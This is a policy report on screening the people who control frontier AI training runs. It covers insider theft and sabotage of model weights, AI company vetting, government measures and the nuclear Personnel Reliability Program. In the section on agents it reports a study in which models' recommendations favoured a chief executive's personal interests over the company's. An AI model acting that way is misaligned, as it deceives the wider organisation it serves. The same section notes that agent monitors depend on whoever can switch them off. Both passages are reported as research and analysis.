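# Should People Who Control Frontier AI Training Runs Be Screened for Reliability?

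## Who controls a frontier training run, and what would screening them mean?

Reliability screening means checking, before people take on a dangerous task and while they do it, whether their health, conduct and judgment make them safe to trust with it. Governments and employers use some form of it for nuclear weapons crews, nuclear power plant workers and airline pilots. Doctors who return to practice after addiction treatment are often monitored in a similar way. A few people at a handful of companies can start, alter, copy or stop the computation that produces the most capable AI systems, and no law requires anyone to check whether they are fit to do so.

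### What a training run is, and what can go wrong

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It starts with a model whose internal numbers are close to random. For weeks or months, tens of thousands of specialized chips or more process batches of text, code and images, adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch, until the model predicts well. Further training turns this model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

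The danger begins before a model is released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies first use a new model internally for weeks or months. Anthropic, a leading developer, used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from late February 2026 and announced it only in April. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters.

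A person with the right access could do several kinds of harm, including theft and sabotage. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and stolen weights would run without the safeguards that the developer puts around its public product. A saboteur could degrade a model or corrupt the research meant to make it safe. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage could compound, because each generation of models helps to build the next. *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes sabotage from the graver possibility that someone secretly alters a model to advance their own interests while it appears to serve everyone else.

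The remaining danger needs no broken rule at all. A leader with full authority looks at worrying evidence and goes ahead anyway.

### The people with real control

Most employees of an AI company could do none of this alone. Control sits mainly with four groups.

The chief executive decides whether a run goes ahead, how much computing power it gets and how long the safety tests may take. A chief executive acting alone can overrule staff who object, and can move or dismiss them. Copying weights or changing code is harder, since a chief executive would usually have to ask someone else to do it. The board can replace the chief executive, though a single member can do little alone. Some companies add a further check. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in the company's governance, must approve a decision to proceed that rests partly on "marginal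 risk", the argument that a new model adds little to the danger that other models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this arrangement.

It is less clear who can order a stop. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks and laws to reconstruct how a typical frontier company is governed. They could not find anyone named as having the power to pause, restrict or reroute AI use inside the company. They found one office that could widen a deployment but none that could narrow it. They note that companies may well have people with these powers without disclosing it. In April, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the public log of changes to its safety policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but it did not name the person who would give the order.

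Research and training leads choose the data, the objectives and the tests, and they usually see the results first. A lead could accept a weak safety result, explain away an alarming one, or approve a run that nobody else has examined closely. Colleagues can often see the same numbers, so they might catch an outright lie, but they are much less likely to catch wishful thinking.

Engineers who can change training code or data are more numerous, and each controls less of the run. One of them could introduce a fault that weakens a model or falsifies a test. A second engineer normally reviews each change, which helps. But reviewers judge changes one at a time, and Carlucci and colleagues found no one in the published frameworks whose job is to track how the safeguards drift as changes add up.

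Administrators run the clusters (the linked machines that do the training) and the storage that holds the weights. Without special controls, an administrator could copy the weights, give someone else access, erase the records of doing so, or halt a run. The classic remedy is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to carry out a critical act alone. In October 2024, Anthropic announced plans for a version in which several people would authorize any access to the weights, and the access would be temporary. But in May 2025 the company placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the security standard it was then applying, and Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 report in which the company acknowledged the same exclusion.

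An insider is a person whose authorized access could do harm, and some insiders work outside headquarters. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used its models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing of it, and that nobody took model weights. A list of people who control a frontier model would not have included those contractors.

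### Fewer people, more agents

The list of people who matter is also getting shorter, because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, now do work that used to take a team. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that went unproved for more than 350 years until Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Rewriting the proof so that a computer could check every step was expected to take years. One researcher and dozens of agents did it in 11 days, and Anthropic reported that the human mathematical input was only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

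Two months later, Lance Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a repeat with 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers. They finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them, though the team had given them 47 results from the earlier proof and a list of 60 statements to establish. Agents have also built more ordinary software in a similar way. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, used 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of working software for about $20,000.

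These results show how much coding and coordination one person can now direct, but not that one person could carry out a frontier training run. A computer could confirm every step of the agents' mathematics, but no comparable check exists for whether a run has produced a safe model. One person's ability to direct this much work weakens an old and mostly unplanned safeguard. A large harmful project used to need many people, and some of them might refuse or tell someone.

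Each of Anthropic's thousand agents worked in a sealed environment without internet access. A filter checked every command before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed what the agents had done. Relying on these controls means trusting whoever sets them up and can switch them off.

There is also some evidence that AI agents favor the person in charge. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories in 5,757 trials, in which the models recommended investments for a fictional company. The recommendations tended to favor the personal incentives of the chief executive the model reported to, even at the company's expense. This setting is very different from a training run, but if the tendency carries over, a staff of agents would resist a bad instruction less than a staff of people would, and the character of the person giving instructions would matter more.

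### Three ways a person can fail

Arguments about whether someone is "fit" to run an AI project often mix three failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

Impairment is the most familiar. An impaired person means well and can normally do the job, but drugs, alcohol, illness or exhaustion have dulled their attention or judgment. An administrator might, for example, delete the wrong files at the end of a thirty-hour shift. Dangerous industries call being free of such impairment at work "fitness for duty." A breath test can detect alcohol in minutes, but depression or early dementia is much harder to spot.

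A person in perfect health may still be disloyal or coerced. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances, misguided ideology, and spying or sabotage for a foreign adversary among the motives for disloyalty. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach people who work on AI, distinguish insiders who act on their own account from those whom an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces. The difference matters in practice because a confidential offer of help might rescue a blackmailed engineer but would not stop a committed spy.

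Another worry is bad judgment or bad character in a healthy and loyal person, such as a chief executive who pushes ahead with a run that a more careful person would stop. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (*Fortune*, September 2026) describes leaders who acknowledge that the technology could be catastrophic even as they race to make it more powerful. That conduct gives no sign of illness or disloyalty. It may reflect poor judgment, or competition may lead sensible people to act this way, in which case a check on the individual would find nothing wrong.

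Personnel security helps less with this failure than with the others. Martin and Mercer use a standard model in which a trustworthy person has integrity, competence, consistency and benign intentions towards you or your organization. Someone could score well on all four from an employer's point of view and still gamble with the safety of strangers, because the gamble is company policy.

The failures can feed one another, of course. Addiction runs up debts, and debts give a foreign recruiter something to work with.

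### Three kinds of check

Reliability screening uses medical examinations, drug tests and reports on conduct, and is best at detecting impairment. Security vetting uses records, finances and foreign ties to check whether a person is likely to spy, steal or give in to coercion. AI companies do some vetting now, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists vetting suited to sensitive AI work among the things that industry and government need to build. In a fit-and-proper test, a regulator or firm judges whether a senior person is honest, competent and sound enough for a post. Financial regulators in many countries apply such tests to bank directors.

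Each check misses some people whom another would catch. A sober spy would probably pass a drug test. A loyal engineer with a drinking problem may have a clean security record for years. A reckless chief executive might pass both checks, and perhaps also the personality test that some boards give to candidates. Calls to "screen AI leaders" are therefore vague unless they specify which failure the screening should catch.

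### The parts of a program

Any serious program has an entry check, continuing evaluation, and removal with a way back.

At the entry check, an employer or agency confirms the person's identity, looks for a criminal record, verifies education and past jobs, and sometimes looks for serious financial or psychological vulnerabilities. Reliability programs add medical checks. The entry check is the part of screening that most people picture, but it is weak on its own. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Their finding covers only insiders who were caught, and a well-run spy may never be caught, so infiltration could be more common than it looks. People also accumulate access as they change jobs, so someone who can reach the model weights may have been checked only for a junior post.

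Continuing evaluation monitors people after they are approved, through repeat tests, confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, and software that flags unusual behavior on company systems. It addresses the timing problem, but Martin and Mercer, who come from protective security and have reason to defend the field, call the evidence base on insider risk "flimsy" and say that practitioners still struggle to find valid early warning signs.

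Removal means taking a person off the dangerous task while someone works out what is wrong. A good program then offers treatment, a new assessment and, if the result allows, a return to the old job. A confidential treatment route lets people report their own problem and get treatment without automatically losing their job. If admitting to depression ends a career, people with depression will keep quiet, and the program will lose its best source of information. Letting people return also limits the harm from a false positive, when a test flags a safe person as unsafe.

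### The case for and the case against

Supporters of screening can point to nuclear plants, which already screen their workers. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, until recently the head of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants. His comparison covers far more than personnel, but it is fair to ask why a reactor operator should face checks that the head of a frontier training run does not. Whether the argument holds depends on questions that can be investigated. Do existing programs find impaired or compromised people before they do harm? Do those people recover and return to work? Would the same methods work where the dangerous act is a line of code or a signature? If AI agents leave fewer people in control, is much closer screening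 of each one justified?

Opponents think the effort is misplaced. In *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, Freese (2026) points out that food safety does not rely on chief executives caring about salmonella, and argues for rules, liability and independent oversight that still work under a bad leader. Security specialists do not treat vetting as the most urgent job either. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, and personnel vetting was not among the ten areas that scored highest for importance. Screening people also does nothing about an AI system that misbehaves on its own, which Delaney and colleagues treat as a separate threat. It is also unclear whether any test could identify the rare dangerous person without flagging many safe ones, whether staff would hide their illnesses, whether a company or government could use the process to get rid of critics, and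 who would dare to fail a founder. A strict two-person rule, which works the same way whoever is on shift, might provide more safety at a lower cost.

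## What screening do AI companies and governments do now?

AI companies decide for themselves how closely to check their staff, and nearly all the checks they describe are meant to keep out spies and thieves. Governments have so far mostly offered help rather than imposed rules, with one abrupt exception in June 2026. Advisers, former intelligence officers and researchers have called for much more, and their proposals are easy to mistake for current practice.

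### Checks before hiring

Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers employees and contractors in the United States, has one of the more detailed lists of checks a company may run before making a formal offer. Anthropic may confirm past jobs and qualifications with referees. It may search lists of people under government sanctions and of "politically exposed persons", meaning officials and others whose position makes bribery more likely. It may also run a basic criminal records check where the role calls for one and the law allows it. The checks vary with the job, and a candidate may go through only one of them.

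Many employers outside AI do the same. The list doesn't include credit checks, questions about foreign contacts, drug tests, or medical or psychological assessments. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says it may collect health information, including the results of health screenings "where applicable", for accommodation, assistance, managing staff and benefits, and legal duties. It doesn't mention assessing fitness for a dangerous task, though managing staff could include that.

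The company may have added to these checks since October 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation in which Anthropic said it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. "Strict" vetting could mean anything from a second phone call to a referee to a full inquiry into someone's finances and foreign ties.

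Anthropic has said more about the threat than about the checks. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to disclose its risks to investors. In that filing, which Constantin quotes, it wrote that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how often this happens, but Anthropic did say that it had already happened.

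A false identity undermines the other checks. Searches of sanctions lists and criminal records for an invented name find nothing. An impostor who uses a real person's identity may even present a real career and real referees. The employer therefore has to establish who the applicant is before relying on any other result.

Anthropic also warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Checks before hiring can't deal with pressure that starts later.

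### Limits on access

Companies also restrict access to parts of their sites. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices, and it keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The *Financial Times* reported these details, citing people familiar with the companies' plans.

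AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on five people who know OpenAI's practices. They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could also see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Several concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

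OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that recent actions show the program is working. It also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. Two people told Reuters that the company is changing course. One of them said the executive in charge of the effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

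The old arrangement had one accidental protection. The repository was so large and tangled that a thief would have struggled to find anything in it, but an AI agent can now read through it.

Access limits determine how many people need screening. If a thousand engineers can see everything, a company must either vet all of them closely or accept the risk. Limiting access to the weights to twenty people makes close vetting practical.

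The limits are less certain to hold against a skilled insider. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard, a decision that has drawn criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes the charge that the company quietly weakened its safety policy, in part by dropping a commitment to strong protection against insiders. Anthropic acknowledged the exclusion in its February 2026 report, so whether it acted quietly is open to dispute.

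### The device behind the television

TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) describes the best-known insider case at an AI company. On or around September 30, 2026, OpenAI discovered a recording device hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room at one of its San Francisco offices. A still from surveillance video, dated October 5, shows a man looking behind that television. The charging document identifies him as Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked at OpenAI as an engineer.

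Federal agents arrested Alfozan that Friday, and OpenAI dismissed him, according to Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Officials say the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors also say that he used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. They allege that he was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family. According to AsiaOne, this person had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge remains an allegation, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

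If the allegation is true, the checks on Anthropic's list would probably not have caught him, because they look for a record, such as a conviction or a sanction, and the government describes a relationship. A question about foreign contacts might have revealed it, but only if the contact began before he was hired and he answered honestly. If it began later, only continuing evaluation could have helped. Companies buy monitoring software to detect odd behavior, such as an engineer searching for executives' travel plans, but someone has to read the alert in time.

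DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers drew a different lesson from the case and called for tighter controls on what employees can see. Such controls would have made the alleged searches harder without requiring anyone to judge his motives or character.

### Hiring the spy-catchers

Companies are hiring more people to do this monitoring. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures on counterintelligence that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and defeating spies.

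| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to mid-November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | no figure given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | no figure given | no figure given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. The increase is steep, but the numbers are small, and some of it may reflect how fast the companies have grown. We also can't tell from hiring figures whether the new staff catch anyone.

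Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares OpenAI's job advertisements for insider risk investigators over time. In early 2024 the company wanted an "insider risk investigator" with three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offers $230,400 to $500,000. The senior investigator will look for threats before they cause an incident and question people where necessary.

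Anthropic advertises for an internal risk investigator who puts the company's people ahead of its data and infrastructure. The investigator handles technical alerts, conducts "sensitive interviews" with staff, and looks into whether outsiders are targeting employees, which protects staff as well as policing them.

Investigators at both companies use the same kinds of software. One kind collects security logs from across the company in one place, another checks for sensitive data leaving the company, and a third models how each person normally behaves on the system and flags sudden changes. Anthropic's privacy policy leaves room for such tools by allowing the company, where the law permits, to monitor everything that staff create, send, download or store on its systems.

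Monitoring of this kind can also wrongly target staff, so they have reason to watch it closely. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after a leak inquiry. The researchers deny leaking, and OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

Because OpenAI requires a clearance, its investigators have passed a much broader check than any that AI companies have described for the engineers they investigate. US officials decide on clearances using guidelines known as SEAD-4, which cover alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions as well as debts and foreign ties.

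### What Washington does

Federal agencies have offered to help with vetting. In early June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form the help could take. Companies can decline. The purpose is to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*), so the help on offer is security vetting, in which a drinking problem would matter only as something a foreign service could exploit.

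Companies might still want this help because of California law. The state, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, requires an employer who commissions certain outside investigations to tell the candidate, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Few counterintelligence officers would want to give a suspected spy that report. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation on access. That would solve the employer's problem, but it could leave employees unable to contest a bad result because they don't know the reasons for it.

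Other government help looks patchy. According to DiMolfetta's *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (2026), military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives call the help one-sided. In December, IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the administration had disbanded a Justice and Commerce Department strike force that fought technology theft. The *Times* also found that the threat comes from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate rivals as well as China.

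The government's most forceful act applied to foreign persons as a group. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, even inside the United States. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in California counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

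Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign staff lost access too. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation, but it could impose similar controls on another model from any company.

Officials had already considered a broader measure, barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, according to reporting by *The Information* cited in Just Security. Industry objections reportedly kept it out of an executive order in June, and it has never been policy.

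A nationality rule is a crude form of screening. It would shut out many safe people and miss an American spy. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 had been born or educated abroad, though some of them will be citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule would not affect.

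The White House accord of September 2026 took a different approach. Leaders of six technology companies signed it and promised four layers of control, according to *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026). Companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team will confirm that those controls work, an outside auditor will assess them, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

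In this account, people appear only as checkers. The signatories promised to track whether a model can hack or help with biological weapons. They made no reported promise about the people who train the model or can switch off the monitoring. The board committee could most easily take on questions about these people, because a board can overrule a chief executive, but the committee's reported task concerns models.

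### What people propose

The most developed proposal in this area borrows from export control. Defense contractors, chip makers and universities that handle controlled technology write a "technology control plan", a document that sets out who may reach what and on what conditions. Just Security argues that AI labs should do the same and match the depth of vetting to the harm each person could do:

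- Most staff would go through no more than a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would answer questions about travel, contacts and business ties in certain countries.
- The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from the clearance guidelines.

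This design is better than a nationality rule because it screens people by what they do, and it also covers the administrator who can copy the weights. But the arms-export rule that serves as a model for the middle group requires screening for contacts with countries under US restrictions, which do not include Saudi Arabia. A lab that copied the rule word for word would have had no reason to ask about the contacts alleged in the OpenAI case.

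The SL5 Task Force has a similar plan. Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale devised at RAND, a research institute, means protection that could defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The task force's standard combines graduated vetting with monitoring and access controls, so that someone who gets past one still has to get past the others.

Some security professionals would look much further into people's private lives. Michael Evanoff, the security chief of Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, recommends that firms whose work affects national security check applicants' backgrounds, finances, social ties and social media, and use a polygraph test where necessary. Huxiu reports that he would also repeat the financial checks after hiring. The polygraph advice would be hard to follow because US law forbids most private employers to use polygraphs.

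Gekker and colleagues want government to share the vetting because hostile states pose threats that no single company can handle. They also call for public funding of security measures that a company could not justify commercially. A lab that vets thoroughly hires more slowly, annoys candidates, and loses researchers to rivals that do not vet.

Screening could considerably reduce the talent available to AI labs. In one recent count, 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, and 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. Export rules already make it hard to employ some of them on certain tasks, because each person needs a separate license application and must stay away from the controlled work while officials consider it. The arms rules go further, with a policy of refusing licenses for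 Chinese nationals, and Just Security expects that labs may have to keep them out of some tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

This means that people who test models for dangerous abilities would face deeper checks than colleagues who make the models more capable, because testers are the most likely to draw weapons information out of the models. If the checks are slow or unpleasant, a lab could run short of safety testers before it runs short of other staff.

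### Impairment, and the people at the top

Almost none of these measures deal with impairment. The companies have described no drug testing, medical review or limit on working hours for people with access to a training run. Monitoring software might notice an exhausted or intoxicated administrator who logs in at strange hours, as a thief might. But the alert would go to someone trained to catch spies, which gives an engineer who knows this a good reason to hide a problem.

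Just Security mentions foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability as factors to borrow from the security clearance guidelines. A lab that adopted the guidelines in full would also take on the sections on alcohol, drugs and mental health, and so would start screening for impairment, perhaps without intending to. It would then be asking medical questions in a process designed to find traitors, with no route to treatment unless it built one.

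Executives are even harder to screen, as the case of Nvidia shows. Nvidia supplies much of the hardware for frontier training, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost that post in November 2026 after he admitted an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed. Ma writes that US officials believe Chinese intelligence recruited her. Jensen Huang told House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy, and China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", according to IANS. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but does not think the affair compromised company secrets.

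Whatever the truth about her, the safeguards around him were the wrong kind. Nvidia spent nearly $4 million on his physical protection in its 2026 financial year and hired 16 counterintelligence staff in 2026. US intelligence officials had warned about the relationship, yet he kept his access to President Trump and senior administration officials.

A recruiter of security chiefs quoted by Huxiu says that security teams have no veto and executives do as they like. A former head of security at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, says that 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of their executives being compromised. That figure is his impression, and he has an interest in more spending on security, but other practitioners describe the same problem. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that by the time a security officer raises a concern, the executive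 may already be too attached to listen. He wants companies to train executives to recognize manipulation and to give other people a way to intervene when an executive won't listen.

O'Neill is talking about spies, but his second suggestion would apply just as well to a chief executive who was ill, drinking heavily or taking reckless risks with a training run. However, an internal investigator who raised such a concern would be reporting on the person who runs the company.

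## How do nuclear weapons and nuclear power programs judge reliability?

The oldest large program of this kind is the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers the people who handle American nuclear weapons. The Pentagon created it in the early 1960s, a few years after Fred Iklé led a RAND study on the risk that a mentally disturbed person might set off a weapon on purpose. The program checks for impairment, disloyalty and poor judgment in a single process, and its long history provides some record of what it catches and misses. The Energy Department has its own version for weapons sites. Nuclear power plants are the closest parallel to an AI company, because private owners do the screening and a regulator checks their work.

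### Which jobs need certification

Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual that governs the military program, commanders classify positions before assessing the people who hold them. Someone in a "critical" position has access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it, could cause a launch, or handles the codes and messages that authorize one. Submarine commanders, bomber pilots, missile crews and technicians who replace a weapon's parts all hold critical positions. "Controlled" positions are for people who can get near a weapon but don't know how to misuse it, such as crane operators, and for many of the armed guards. Clerks and cooks in the same unit don't need certification.

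"Technical knowledge" and "access" have narrower meanings here than in everyday use. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to deliberately do something to a weapon that could go unnoticed in normal operations and could arm it, detonate it or make it work less well. Access means the opportunity to tamper, so visitors don't have it while they are watched by a certified person who could recognize an unauthorized act. Commanders must keep the number of certified posts to the minimum the mission requires, and they review the list every year.

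### Judging the person

Every certified person answers to a certifying official, an officer or civilian manager who sees them often enough to keep judging how they work and behave. Doctors and investigators supply information, but the official is accountable for the certification decision.

The official starts with the security investigation. A critical position requires eligibility for Top Secret information, and a controlled position requires eligibility for Secret. Both normally require an investigation completed within the past five years, and investigators repeat it every five years. Some people who work on nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests about spying. The vetting that AI companies describe mostly goes no further than this stage and is usually much less thorough.

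A specially trained clinician then reads the candidate's medical, mental health and dental records. If the records don't have enough information, the clinician examines the candidate and, if there is reason to, brings in a mental health specialist. The clinician alone decides which medical facts bear on reliability and passes only those to the certifying official. This separation keeps much of the candidate's private information from their boss. An AI company's insider-risk team would need a similar separation before asking anyone about their health.

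The next steps are a review of the personnel file and an interview. The certifying official must conduct the interview in person, and it can't be part of a routine welcome briefing. The official explains the standards and the candidate's duty to report their own and their colleagues' problems. Drug testing is mandatory for military and civilian staff, while contracts set the rules for contractors.

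The official weighs conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment, security violations and misuse of computers. For each topic, the manual lists facts that count in a person's favor and facts that count against them. Debts from a divorce or a medical emergency count for less than debts from gambling, and emotional instability after a death in the family may not count against someone once it has passed. The official then makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment".

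Some of the criteria are very loose. Candidates need "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", and an official who loses confidence in someone's reliability must remove them. This lets commanders act on well-founded worries that fit no category, but it also lets them act on grudges. Other rules leave no room for judgment. Anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks is disqualified, though earlier marijuana use isn't automatically disqualifying.

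### Continuing evaluation

Certifying officials must observe certified people often, on and off duty, for as long as they hold the job. Certified people must report anything about themselves or each other that might affect reliability. Those who work out of their commander's sight agree to let officials look at their police records, credit reports and medical files. A senior officer or civilian executive must approve such an arrangement, with a written plan for extra interviews, drug tests or credit checks to make up for the missing observation. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds a drug test every calendar year for all certified service members.

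When medical treatment, a prescription or short-term stress might affect someone's work, a clinician advises the certifying official, who decides whether the person should stop that work until it is over. Suspected suicidal behavior leads to suspension until a mental health professional has assessed the person. The manual lets victims of sexual assault keep their report confidential, and the clinician can recommend a suspension without telling the commander the reason.

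Suspension takes someone off nuclear duties without starting to remove them from the program. It lasts up to three months at first, and the certifying official can extend it to a year. Decertification removes the person from the program and goes on their permanent record. The certifying official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior reviewing official then looks at each case. The reviewer may ask the person, the clinician or the personnel office for more information. Each service writes its own due-process rules, but the reviewer belongs to the organization seeking the removal.

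Someone who has lost certification can return only if the head of the service or agency approves, and must then go through the entry screening again. Someone who lost certification over alcohol must first complete intensive treatment, follow an aftercare program strictly for a year and get a favorable psychological evaluation.

### The two-person rule

The military does not rely on screening alone. The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or a critical part of one. Both people must be certified, and each must know the task well enough to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other. In the underground centers that control Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. A launch normally also requires a second crew in another center to agree. Coded locks on the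 weapons prevent an officer without the code from using them.

The two-person rule makes modest screening far more useful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one certified person in a thousand would misuse a weapon if left alone with it. If commanders paired people at random, both members of a team would be dangerous about once in a million pairings, and the two would still have to discover each other's intentions and agree on a plan. A program can therefore tolerate some errors in its judgments of individuals.

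The two-person rule works only if the two people's failings are independent, which isn't the case for friends who recruit each other or colleagues who share a bad habit. The manual's rules address a simple version of this problem. An official can grant interim certification before a background investigation is finished, but supervisors and entry guards must know about it, the person's badge must show it, and two people with interim status may not form a team.

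### What decertification counts prove

Herbert Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the program when it covered more than 100,000 people. In the late 1970s, the services decertified about 5,000 people a year, between 4 and 5 percent of those certified. In the mid-1970s, the most common reason was drug abuse, followed by a broad category of mental and physical conditions and character traits. By the late 1980s, the yearly removal rate had fallen to about 3 percent.

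The figures show that commanders used their power to remove people, but not that those people would have done any harm. Most had probably smoked marijuana, broken rules or become ill, and few such people go on to attack a weapon. The fall in the removal rate is even harder to interpret. Drug use in the armed forces dropped in the 1980s, so there may have been fewer people to remove. Recruiters may also have screened better, or commanders may have become less willing to lose trained staff.

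A count of removals also leaves out the people the program missed. In 1991 Abrams, a physician at Stanford, described a year at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 certified people were responsible for 1,700 nuclear weapons, 1,500 of them aboard Trident submarines. In January 1989 a young marine who had talked about suicide shot himself while on guard there. The program depends on colleagues to report such talk and on commanders to act on it.

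The Pentagon could learn more from its yearly report on the program. The form in the Department of Defense manual has spaces for the number of certified people, decertifications by reason, and reinstatements, but not for suspensions or how each problem came to light. If commanders recorded whether a case began with a drug test, a colleague's report or the person's own admission, the Pentagon could find out which parts of the program detect problems. An AI company starting its own program could record this from the first day at almost no cost.

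Nobody has ever set off an American nuclear weapon without authority, as defenders of the program can fairly point out. But that was also true before the program began. Locks, guards and the two-person rule have all contributed to the record since then, so there is no way to tell how much of it is due to screening.

### Cheating crews and guards on LSD

In January 2014, Air Force investigators looking into drug possession by officers found that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sending one another the answers to their monthly proficiency exam. The investigation eventually implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's missile crew force, for cheating or for knowing about it and keeping quiet.

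Missile crew posts are critical positions, so the officers in the test-cheating scandal had been through the investigation, the medical review and the interview. Each also had a duty to report colleagues whose conduct raised doubts, but peer reporting failed because cheating had become normal among them. Pairing officers gave no protection either, since both members of a crew might be cheating. Still, cheating on a test is very different from misusing a missile, and the scandal is not evidence that these officers would have launched one.

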